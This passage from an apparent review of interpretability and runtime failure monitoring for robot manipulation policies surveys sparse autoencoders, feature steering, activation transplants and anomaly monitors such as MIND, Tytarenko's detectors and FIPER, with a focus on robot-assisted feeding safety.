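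In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) attribute this to superposition. A network tracks more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers that also encode parts of other quantities.

Suppose a layer in a feeding robot's network had only two numbers to represent three facts. It might store "the spoon is near the lips" as (1, 0), "the mouth is open" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "there is food on the spoon" as (−0.5, −0.87). A first number of −0.5 could then mean an open mouth or a loaded spoon. The two numbers together identify the fact if only one is true. But if the mouth is open and the spoon is loaded, the two codes add up to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three. Storing more facts than there are numbers, which is called superposition, works well only when few of the facts are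 active at once, and the main method for undoing it relies on the same condition.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to look for a fact is a linear probe. An engineer labels recorded moments, for instance as "gripper near the bowl" or not, and fits one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high when the fact is true. If this also works on new recordings, the activation contains the fact in an easily readable form. Ahmed and colleagues probed π0.5 while it controlled a real arm. Their probes reached a median AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

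A probe can score well at detecting a fact even if the policy doesn't use that fact. In one part of an untrained copy of the network, the probes still scored 0.87, because the camera image and joint readings pass through it whatever its weights are.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report a more worrying gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. In all five VLAs they studied, a probe on the late layers could identify the kind of instruction the robot had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. They conclude that most of these models rely on the instruction only when the scene leaves the task open. A feeding robot that behaved the same way might keep feeding someone who had said "no more, please", because the bowl of yoghurt and the person's face were still in view.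 A person's refusal therefore needs a way to reach the motors without passing through the VLA.

Probes find only what an engineer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, usually more than the layer has numbers, and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

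Each direction is a feature, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i.$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises heavy use of features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. In the two-number example, the autoencoder can rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) exactly from one unit of "the mouth is open", at a penalty of $\lambda$. Two units of that feature plus one of each of the others give the same result, at a penalty of $4\lambda$. Training favours the first solution, which is the one a person can read. Ahmed and colleagues learned 16,384 features for one layer of OpenVLA, of which only 40 to 50 were active in a typical activation.

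To name the features, Ahmed and colleagues listed candidate concepts in advance and gave a feature a concept's name only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on recordings that weren't used to choose it. A named feature could still be inactive for up to 95 per cent of the moments when its concept was true. An active feature named "bowl grasped" is therefore good evidence that the robot has the bowl, but an inactive one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

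### An accurate copy can still break the policy

Engineers can check an autoencoder by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's copy and running the robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this at several layers in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the copy captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet the policy's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 steps, so a small error can lead to the wrong step, and the errors then compound as the robot moves. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept at least 95 per cent success at every layer tested.

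Even π0.5 tolerates only some kinds of error. Grant and colleagues averaged its activations over the 50 parts of a coming movement before copying them. The copy still captured more than 95 per cent of the variation, but the average success rate fell from 90 to 3 per cent. The missing variation evidently contained what the robot needed to distinguish approaching an object from grasping it. A dictionary of features that explains nearly all of the activity in a care robot's policy may therefore omit the part that governs contact.

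*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) offers a partial answer. It describes an autoencoder that can weight each error in its copy by the error's effect on the predicted movement, which preserves the movement better but makes the copy less accurate. Its features also have several coordinates each. A single feature with three coordinates can hold the position of a robot's hand, which an ordinary autoencoder tends to split into many features that each cover a small region.

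The new features gave a modest gain in control. In one test, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers edited features to try to redirect the robot's predicted reach from one to the other. When they edited features at the noun in the instruction, they needed an average of about two new features or 3.5 ordinary ones for a similar effect. But each new feature has three coordinates, so editing the new features changed more numbers. When the researchers edited the image features instead, the ordinary ones reproduced 97 per cent of the full effect and the new ones 85 per cent.

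### Pushing on a feature

A feature's name describes when it is active. To find out whether the feature affects the robot's movement, researchers use steering, which changes the feature while the robot works. *RoboIRS* describes the basic operation as $h' = h + c\,v$, where $h$ is an activation between two layers, $v$ is the feature's direction and $c$ is the strength of the change. Steering leaves the network's trained weights unchanged. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already used this general method to change speed and direction, in simulation and on a real arm. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine steering with probes, so that a reading from the network can determine the change to the activation.

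Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found a feature in π0.5 that was active whenever the gripper hovered over an object before grasping it. When they strengthened this feature, the simulated arm went to the object and stayed above it without picking it up. A second feature was active while the arm carried something to its destination. Strengthening it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one run pushing a basket out of the way. Both effects matched what the features appeared to represent, but many features that were equally easy to interpret had weak or unpredictable effects.

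Ahmed and colleagues tested steering more systematically by holding single features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

On π0.5, the same method moved the arm the wrong way. Strengthening a feature that was active before movements along one axis reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so the problem wasn't how the features had been named. A feature can accurately predict a movement and still reduce it when strengthened. If an engineer strengthened a "move the spoon away" feature in such a policy without testing it first, the spoon could move towards the face.

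Switching features off also has very different effects in different parts of the network. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone, which processes the image and instruction, and an action expert, which produces the movement. Jin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time. In the backbone, the average success rate never fell by more than three percentage points. In the action expert, switching off the features they ranked as most important reduced it from 96 per cent to between 0 and 15 per cent. Weakening a feature gradually didn't give fine control, because success collapsed within a narrow range of strengths.

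Milder changes could be useful. Strengthening one feature by half made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6 cm higher on average, and strengthening another raised it by 7 cm. No run failed in either case. A caregiver might welcome such an adjustment if a robot kept dragging a sleeve across someone's skin. But the first feature came from a random sample, so changing a feature can have a useful effect even if nobody understands the feature. On a real arm, Jin and colleagues kept their changes small because strong ones could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. Nobody should tune a care robot this way while it is touching a patient.

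### Transplanting the activity of another task

Steering changes a direction or two and leaves the rest of the activity in place. Grant and colleagues replaced whole layers. They first recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A. They then gave the robot task B in a different scene and, at every step, overwrote the activations with the recording:

$$h_t^{B} \leftarrow h_t^{A} \quad \text{at the chosen layers.}$$

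If the overwritten layers contained only an abstract goal such as "pick up the cup", the rest of the network might still aim the arm using scene B. If they contained a particular path, the arm would repeat the path from task A, as it did in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5.

| Model | Tests | Movement followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
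| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

The percentages in the third column leave out steps when the movement resembled both tasks about equally. That makes little difference for π0.5 but removes 60 per cent of the steps for X-VLA. Random pushes of the same size scored between 45 and 50 per cent in π0.5 on a similar measure, so the averages for GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA may be little better than chance. SmolVLA's arm followed task A in 79 per cent of cases when the recording replaced activity in the action expert and in 26 per cent when it replaced activity in the vision-language part, a difference that its average does not show.

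Grant and colleagues then repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When they injected the recording of a block-stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, injecting the toy recording and instructing the arm to stack blocks, it carried out the injected task in 18 of 26 runs. The other eight runs failed after the arm tried and failed to grasp the toy.

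In one test, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed and reopened its gripper there, grasping empty air or, if another block now lay there, picking up the wrong one. They conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move.

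The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears from the numbers. It overwrites the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, so little of the network remains after them to correct the aim. Grant and colleagues report that when they also reuse the original run's random numbers, the network outputs exactly the recorded movement. Replaying the motor commands without any network would presumably miss a moved object in the same way. Without the injection, the policy reached the object in its new position.

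A weaker intervention is more informative. When Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded and current activity equally, the movement followed task A in 34 of 35 simulated runs, whereas an average of two movements might be expected to fall between them. They also found that disturbing the action expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place without hesitation, while disturbing the vision-language part tended to make it stall. An investigator could use this difference as a first clue after an accident, although faults in a real policy may not resemble an injected recording.

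The arm was handling blocks and a toy, so applying this result to a care recipient is an inference. Suppose the woman in the wheelchair slides 12 cm down in her seat. If her new posture triggers a movement tied to her usual posture, and nothing corrects its aim, the spoon will arrive where her mouth used to be, which is now roughly level with her eyes or forehead. The normal policy succeeded with moved objects, so this failure is not inevitable, but the near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO show that it can happen. A team could check a feeding policy for this fault without examining the network's internals, by moving a manikin's head between runs and seeing where the spoon goes.

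### From features to a diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues built a system called MIND to find the cause of such a fault while the robot is working. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, for example, the policy may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or started closing the gripper too early. MIND attributes the failure to closing too early if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not.

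At every step, MIND stores five numbers for each named feature. One records whether the feature is active now. Three record how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was active, and the fifth records how often it has recently switched on and off. A weighted sum turns these numbers into a failure score, $s = w \cdot z + w_0$, and MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a plain sum, it divides exactly into contributions:

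$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j),$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the usual value of number $j$ in successful runs and $\bar{s}$ the usual score. In one failed OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the task had gone wrong. The feature for closing the gripper contributed 30 per cent of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever become active. A small language model then turned such a record into a sentence.

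To see whether the names helped, Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that received the full, unnamed activations. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
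| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The named features and the full activations were about equally good at separating failures from successes. But on simulated π0.5, at the chosen alarm threshold, the named features caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs, compared with 95 and 6 per cent for the full activations. Their median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the full activations. At ten steps a second, a spoon moving at 10 cm per second would still travel 10 cm before that alarm.

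On the real arm, neither monitor's score was statistically distinguishable from chance. A variant that averaged several monitors scored 0.84 on the pot task, where it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings. Their operator stopped a failing run after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in failed runs showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA. This problem would be worse in care, because a good caregiver would stop the spoon as soon as something looked wrong.

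MIND was much worse at diagnosing failures than at detecting them. It identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16. In the group of tasks where detection was perfect, the diagnosis was right in only 2 of 19 cases. On the real pot task, MIND correctly diagnosed only 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score, partly because the features for holding the lid became active briefly in runs where the robot never grasped it.

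In simulation, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about matters such as grasping nevertheless agreed with OpenVLA's recorded features. An accident investigator could therefore receive a fluent account that describes the features accurately but explains the failure wrongly. A richer list of concepts might help, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the phases needed to distinguish π0.5's failures could not be read linearly from its action expert.

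### Memorised scenes or general skills

Swann and colleagues' findings about the features are less encouraging. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different recordings, and memorised if it responds to one recording or a few nearly identical scenes. By their count, 97 per cent of π0.5's features were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89 per cent after training on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real-robot recordings. For OpenVLA, the figure was 99.6 per cent.

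These percentages come from a classifier fitted to just 30 features that the researchers labelled by hand. It uses statistics such as the share of recordings in which a feature is active, so it can misclassify a general feature that responds to a rare event. A feature for coughing, active in three meals out of a hundred, might count as memorised even if it responded to every cough. Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the percentages between models rather than taking them at face value. A memorised feature can also be interpretable. The researchers checked 120 features by hand and could interpret 95.

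Ahmed and colleagues object that Swann and colleagues averaged all the activations in a frame into one before fitting the autoencoder, which mixes the image, the instruction and the coming movement. The objection is plausible because averaging did damage in Grant and colleagues' tests, although those averaged only over the parts of a movement. Using separate activations and a fixed naming rule, Ahmed and colleagues found features in OpenVLA whose names still fit on a task not used in any part of MIND.

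The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though. On each group of tasks, at most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features kept the same concept labels on new starting positions. That is about 0.4 per cent, close to the share that Swann and colleagues classed as general in the same model. The other features may represent something missing from the list of concepts, so they aren't necessarily memorised. But Ahmed and colleagues showed that useful general features exist, and such features can still be rare.

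The comparison between training sets is more useful for care. More varied recordings went with more general features, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results from varied layouts. Features can also help trace a behaviour to the training data behind it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* identified the training data linked to a feature for recovering from failure. Excluding less than 1.4 per cent of the small pieces into which the model divides its data removed that behaviour. A care team could use the same method to find the few recordings that teach a robot to back away from a clenched jaw, and then collect more of them.

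### Policies that are readable by construction

An engineer can avoid much of this investigation by building a policy from parts that people can read. A decision tree, for example, is a series of tests on named quantities. A tree for feeding might test whether the mouth is open, whether the spoon is within 5 cm of the lips and whether the force exceeds 2 newtons. Each path through the tree would end in a command such as "wait" or "advance slowly".

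Engineers can distil a decision tree from a trained network by adapting DAgger so that the network, rather than a human expert, corrects the tree's mistakes in simulation. If the tree controls the robot, the path taken through its questions is the reason for the movement. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains its movements, the explanation can fail wherever the two disagree. Even if they agree at each step with 99 per cent probability, independently of the other steps, they will disagree at least once in 87 per cent of spoonfuls lasting 200 steps, since $1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87$.

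Trees become hard to read when movements must be precise. With six inputs divided into ten ranges each, a tree that needed a separate command for every combination would have a million endings. A short tree is easier to read, but it moves the spoon in coarse steps, which is awkward near the lips. Trees also need named inputs. Assistive Gym supplies these, but in a home a vision network would have to infer from camera images whether the mouth is open, and using a tree would not make that network's errors easier to explain.

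Some feeding robots already use modular pipelines. Anyone who understands the design of Wong and colleagues' arm can predict, without running a trial, that it will miss a head that moves after the camera has located it. Grant and colleagues needed more than 420,000 robot runs, almost all simulated, to study comparable questions in six neural policies.

Readable designs are less flexible. The spring equation that moves this arm can't respond to a cough or a turned head unless an engineer adds a rule for it, and a pipeline for feeding is of little use for dressing. Measuring how much performance a readable design loses at the same task would require a trial in which both kinds of policy feed the same people.

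Some designs make only the upper level readable. FEAST's behaviour tree is one example, although the language model that edits it could misinterpret what the user wants. *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA that first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then produces the movement. A carer who read an equivalent subtask for feeding, such as "bring the spoon to the mouth", would know what the robot was attempting but not how hard the spoon would press or where the network had located the mouth.

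### Does safety need interpretability?

Engineers can limit some harms without understanding the policy. A certified limiter works with any policy, and testers can move a manikin's head to check whether a policy depends on fixed positions. Grant and colleagues, who have reason to promote internal analysis, still advise developers to test a VLA in changed scenes before using it. MIND's results also support this view, because unnamed activations detected failures about as well as named features.

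However, outer limits work only for hazards that someone can define and measure from outside. A force cap, for example, doesn't stop a robot from feeding soup to someone who is coughing. Testing could reveal how often a policy makes that mistake, but confirming that it is rare enough would take millions of hours of trials. Swann and colleagues argue that developers need to look past success rates because safety in a home depends on the situation as well as on force and distance.

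Internal analysis could shorten the search for such hazards, most convincingly by showing what information a policy lacks. Suppose that engineers record meals with volunteers who cough on request, then train a probe to detect coughing from the policy's internal activations. If the probe works, they have learned little, because a policy can encode information without using it, as π0.5 did with the word "not". If no probe works at any layer, they have a strong warning that the policy may be unable to respond to a cough, though not proof, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The test takes only a few hours of recording, and if it reveals a problem, engineers can give the robot a separate cough detector or add coughing to the training data.

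Certification is a harder test, because an assessor couldn't accept a diagnosis that is right in 15 of 48 cases as the explanation that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires of some machines. Features also belong to a particular trained network, so after every retraining, engineers would have to recheck the old names and possibly learn new features, as well as repeat the behavioural tests. For now, an assessor has better grounds for trusting a simple limiter around an opaque policy than an explained policy with no limiter.

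Accountability is the best reason to keep working on interpretability. If a robot presses a spoon against a clenched jaw, who is responsible may depend on whether the camera was badly placed, the network failed to register the jaw, or the network registered it but had never been trained to stop the arm. A force log can't distinguish these cases. A record of the network's activations might, if investigators test their explanation by replaying the situation in simulation with the suspected features changed. Manufacturers could start storing these records before the methods for reading them are reliable, as long as care recipients agree to the recording and know who can see it.

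## Tests of monitors that stop a failing policy

A runtime monitor, such as MIND, raises an alarm or stops the arm when something looks wrong. It is meant to protect a person during feeding, whereas records of the network's activity may help investigators after an accident. The monitor doesn't have to explain the fault, but it must raise the alarm early enough for a stop to help, without raising too many false alarms.

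### Feeding monitors before neural policies

Researchers at Georgia Tech built a series of these monitors for robot feeding between 2016 and 2019. Their robot, a two-armed PR2 on wheels, used preprogrammed movements that it adjusted to the position of the user's mouth. The monitors therefore detected unusual events, such as a knock on the arm, rather than a trained policy's mistakes.

Park, Erickson and colleagues, in *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation*, described an early version in 2016. It used four signals: the force on the spoon, the sound nearby, and the distance and angle between spoon and mouth. The researchers fitted a statistical model to successful feedings, so that it captured how these signals normally change as the spoon approaches, enters the mouth and leaves. During a new feeding, the model estimated how far the movement had progressed,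 $\gamma$, and how probable the readings so far were. The monitor raised an alarm when

$$\log P(\text{readings}) < \mu(\gamma) - c\,\sigma(\gamma),$$

where $\mu(\gamma)$ and $\sigma(\gamma)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that log-probability at the same stage of successful feedings. The constant $c$ sets the sensitivity. A small $c$ catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms.

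Six able-bodied volunteers each took part in 20 successful feedings and 12 disrupted ones. In the disrupted feedings, either the researchers shifted the robot's estimate of the mouth's position by 3 to 8 cm, or the volunteer pushed the arm, shouted "stop" or turned away. The four signals together distinguished successful feedings from disrupted ones better than any single signal did. Force alone did poorly, perhaps because the force on a spoon in someone's mouth fluctuates even during a normal feeding. A force limit can still prevent a hard blow.

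Park, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, added a neural network that identified the cause of each anomaly. With eight able-bodied volunteers, the monitor detected 12 kinds of anomaly with 83 per cent accuracy and identified their causes with 81 per cent accuracy. In a later test at the home of Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia, detection accuracy was similar, at 86 per cent, but accuracy in identifying causes fell to 54 per cent.

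The last of these detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2018), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder*, trained it only on good feedings, so it rebuilt familiar readings well and strange ones badly, and a poor copy signalled an anomaly. Using 17 raw signals, including the torque in each joint of the arm, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.871, which means that a randomly chosen spoiled feeding would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one about 87 per cent of the time. The best detector that used a statistical model and four hand-picked signals scored 0.812.

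The paper reports 1,555 feedings with 24 people, but 1,203 of those were good feedings used only for early training. The test used 352 feedings with eight people, and the detector tested on each person had been trained on data from the other seven. Nearly half of the 352 feedings were anomalous, far more than at an ordinary meal. The volunteers were 19 to 35 years old and produced many of the anomalies on instruction, for example by eating aggressively or covering their faces. They kept their upper bodies still to imitate limited mobility. Because they could not produce a genuine spasm on request, the scores are little evidence of how well the detector would catch one.

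*Multimodal anomaly detection for assistive robots* compared eight detectors and found that larger artificial anomalies generally triggered alarms sooner. A slow drift towards the cheek could therefore go undetected for longer than a sudden knock.

In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) tested the feeding system with eight people with motor impairments. For this test, they made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms. This was reasonable, because the study wasn't about the monitor and an experimenter stood by with a stop button. But the trial doesn't show whether these users would have tolerated the monitor at its normal sensitivity.

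### Judging a policy by someone else's runs

Monitoring is harder when a trained policy moves the arm, because the monitor is trained on recordings of the demonstrators but has to detect failures in runs by the policy, which never moves in quite the same way. A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar will stop a policy that is doing the task well in a new way, but one that is too tolerant will miss failures. Tytarenko calls this the "policy stopping problem" and tested two solutions in Assistive Gym.

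The difficulty is greatest with diffusion policies. Some other policies assign a probability to each movement they propose, and a low probability can serve as a warning. A diffusion policy outputs only a plan, and the plan's probability is hard to calculate.

Tytarenko's first solution uses five networks that each predict what the robot's sensors will read next. All five train on the same demonstrations but start from different random numbers. In familiar situations, they learn to give nearly the same answer. In unfamiliar ones, the data don't settle the answer and the predictions tend to spread apart. With $K = 5$ networks, the uncertainty is

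$$U = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{K-1}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(f_i^{\,l}-\bar f^{\,l}\right)^2},$$

where $f_i^{\,l}$ is network $i$'s prediction for sensor reading $l$ and $\bar f^{\,l}$ is the average of the five. Suppose that the networks predict the spoon's distance from the mouth. If they answer 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1 cm, that reading adds 0.04 to $U$. If they answer 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm, it adds 0.79. One version of the method looks at a single moment, while a better one takes in everything since the start of the run. Either can fail if all five networks make the same wrong prediction.

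The other solution adapts MVT-Flow, an existing method for finding anomalies in recordings of robots. It uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network $f$ that converts a recording $x$ into numbers with a simple, known distribution $p_Z$. Because the conversion is reversible, the probability density of the original recording follows from a standard formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

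The first term is high when the converted numbers are typical, and the second corrects for how much the conversion stretches the data. A recording with a low probability counts as an anomaly.

MVT-Flow expects a complete recording, but a monitor has to decide while the run is still going on. Tytarenko therefore cut the training runs off at random points and blanked out the rest. This created a new problem, because a run that ends in failure often starts like a good one, and the network would learn to treat any normal beginning as fully normal. To counter this, Tytarenko gave shorter pieces less weight in training:

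$$w = \max\left(\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{199}},\; 0.1\right),$$

where $K$ is now the number of steps kept, out of at most 200. A piece of 100 steps has a weight of about 0.7, and a piece of 20 steps about 0.3.

### Four simulated care tasks

Tytarenko trained four diffusion policies for a simulated Jaco arm, one for each task. The feeding policy learned from 250 demonstrations by a human operator. The policies for moving a person's arm, bathing a person in bed and scratching an itch each learned from 1,000 demonstrations by another policy, which had learned by trial and error. This other policy seldom succeeded at bathing, so its demonstrations covered that task poorly.

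The table shows how well each monitor separated failures from successes after observing the first 10 per cent, the first 30 per cent or all of the maximum run length. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of successful runs that the monitor flagged when set to catch 95 per cent of failures. At that setting, a monitor guessing at random would flag 95 per cent of successful runs.

| Task | Monitor | After 10% | After 30% | After 100% |
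|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Flow | 0.77, 64% | 0.84, 50% | 1.00, 0.1% |
| Feeding | Five predictors | 0.79, 51% | 0.83, 60% | 1.00, 0.1% |
| Moving an arm | Flow | 0.88, 72% | 0.89, 67% | 0.99, 3% |
| Moving an arm | Five predictors | 0.72, 84% | 0.68, 85% | 0.99, 2% |
| Bathing in bed | Flow | 0.72, 87% | 0.77, 67% | 0.94, 22% |
| Bathing in bed | Five predictors | 0.77, 88% | 0.74, 80% | 1.00, 0.1% |
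| Scratching | Flow | 0.74, 81% | 0.79, 84% | 0.91, 30% |
| Scratching | Five predictors | 0.56, 88% | 0.77, 82% | 0.93, 7% |

Tytarenko's conclusion that the adapted flow method consistently beats the original MVT-Flow is broadly true of the AUROC at the early marks, but not of false alarms. In the arm-moving task, for example, the adapted version flagged 67 per cent of good runs at the 30 per cent mark, compared with 43 per cent for the original.

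These monitors also had an easier task than they would in a home. At each step they received fewer than 100 exact numbers from the simulator instead of camera images. Tytarenko leaves vision-based tasks to future work.

### Ten false alarms for every failure caught

Failures are rare, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent raises far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a robot delivers 100 spoonfuls and five of them are going to fail. At the 30 per cent mark, the flow monitor catches 95 per cent of the failures, or 4.75 on average. It also flags half of the 95 good spoonfuls, or 47.5, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

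With the same settings, waiting would reduce the false alarms to about 20 at the halfway mark, six at the 75 per cent mark and almost none at the end. By then, the spoon has usually already been in the mouth. Some of the five failing runs may still have been going well at the 30 per cent mark, and in that case no monitor could have detected the fault at that point.

The calculation depends on whether failures or successes count as "positive" in the false-positive rate, which Tytarenko doesn't state. Research on out-of-distribution detection often treats familiar examples as the positives. On that reading, the monitor would leave 95 per cent of good spoonfuls alone, raising 4.75 false alarms. That would be much less annoying for the person being fed, but the monitor would miss half of the failures at the 30 per cent mark, catching only 2.5.

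The near-perfect scores at the end are suspect on either reading. Tytarenko notes that failed runs last for the full time allowed, while most successful runs finish within 50 to 75 per cent of it. A rule that flagged every run still unfinished at the 80 per cent mark would therefore separate most failures from successes without any other information about the robot. The bathing results seem to show this effect, since the five predictors scored an AUROC of only 0.71 at the 75 per cent mark, then 1.00 at the end.

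Tytarenko doesn't report how many runs were tested, so it is hard to know how precise the 0.1 per cent is. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of good runs. Several methods have the same figure, which may mean that they raised no false alarms in a smaller test.

### Setting the alarm level from successful runs

Someone has to choose the threshold score at which a monitor raises its alarm. Tytarenko hand-tuned a separate threshold for each part of the run. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a small number of successful runs and gives a guarantee about false alarms.

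In its simplest form, an engineer has the robot deliver nine successful spoonfuls, notes the highest suspicion score that each one reached, and sets the alarm at the highest of these nine peaks. If the tenth spoonful is also successful and takes place under the same conditions, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the tenth sets off the alarm is therefore at most one in ten. With $M$ successful runs, the chance is at most

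$$\frac{1}{M+1}.$$

This holds for any score, even a poor one, and covers the whole run rather than a single check. Nobody has to record a failure, a great advantage when a failure could mean a spoon pressed into someone's gum.

A false-alarm rate of one in ten spoonfuls is still too high, because it allows an average of four false alarms in a 40-spoonful meal. Limiting them to an average of one every ten meals requires a rate of one in 400, and calibrating the monitor to that rate takes 399 successful spoonfuls. A care recipient would eat that many in about ten meals, but until then the robot would have to feed her without a calibrated monitor, perhaps with a carer at the stop button.

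The guarantee has two serious gaps. It doesn't cover failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also depends on the new run happening under the same conditions as the calibration runs. If the engineer calibrated the monitor with healthy volunteers, the guarantee doesn't extend to a woman with a weak neck. Even if the engineer calibrated it with her, the guarantee no longer holds when she gets a new cushion or tires towards the end of a meal, or when the engineer updates the policy. The guarantee is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

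### From Sentinel to FIPER

Newer monitors track the policy's own output as well as the robot's surroundings. Agia describes Sentinel, a system with two parts. The first, STAC, compares each action chunk with the previous one where the two overlap in time, and its score rises when they contradict each other. The second uses a vision-language model to check from camera images whether the task is progressing.

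*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision-language models are slow and detect errors only once they are visible. It also argues that STAC's score can jump when nothing is wrong, because a policy that has learned to approach from either side has to choose one at some point.

Their own monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two warning signs appear together. One is a run of unfamiliar observations. To measure this, FIPER uses a network $g$ with random, fixed weights and trains a second network $f_\theta$ to reproduce its output on successful runs. The score is the gap between them,

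$$s(O) = \|f_\theta(O) - g(O)\|,$$

where $O$ is the policy's recent observations. The gap is small for the kind of scene that $f_\theta$ trained on and usually grows for a new one. Both networks receive the images after the policy's own vision layers have processed them, so changes that the policy ignores should have less effect on the score.

The other sign is uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER has the policy produce many plans for the same moment and measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. If half of the plans bring the spoon in from the left and half from the right, their variance is large, but their entropy is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because they fill just two groups. If the plans spread evenly over ten directions, the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The higher entropy in the second case indicates that the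 policy is uncertain about what to do.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair into position. They changed the size or position of objects to provoke failures. Accuracy in the table below is the average of the share of failures the monitor caught and the share of successes it did not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The alarm time is a fraction of the longest permitted run and counts only failures the monitor caught.

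| Monitor | Accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Score from FAIL-Detect, which uses observations only | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| FIPER, scattered plans only | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both signs together | 0.78 | 0.30 |

FIPER was the most accurate on average, and it warned earlier than the two older scores. If a robot took 20 seconds to feed someone a spoonful, FIPER's average alarm would come about six seconds after the start of the run. We can't tell from this how much time remained before something went wrong. MIND's tests measured the delay from the start of the failure, which is more useful for judging safety during feeding.

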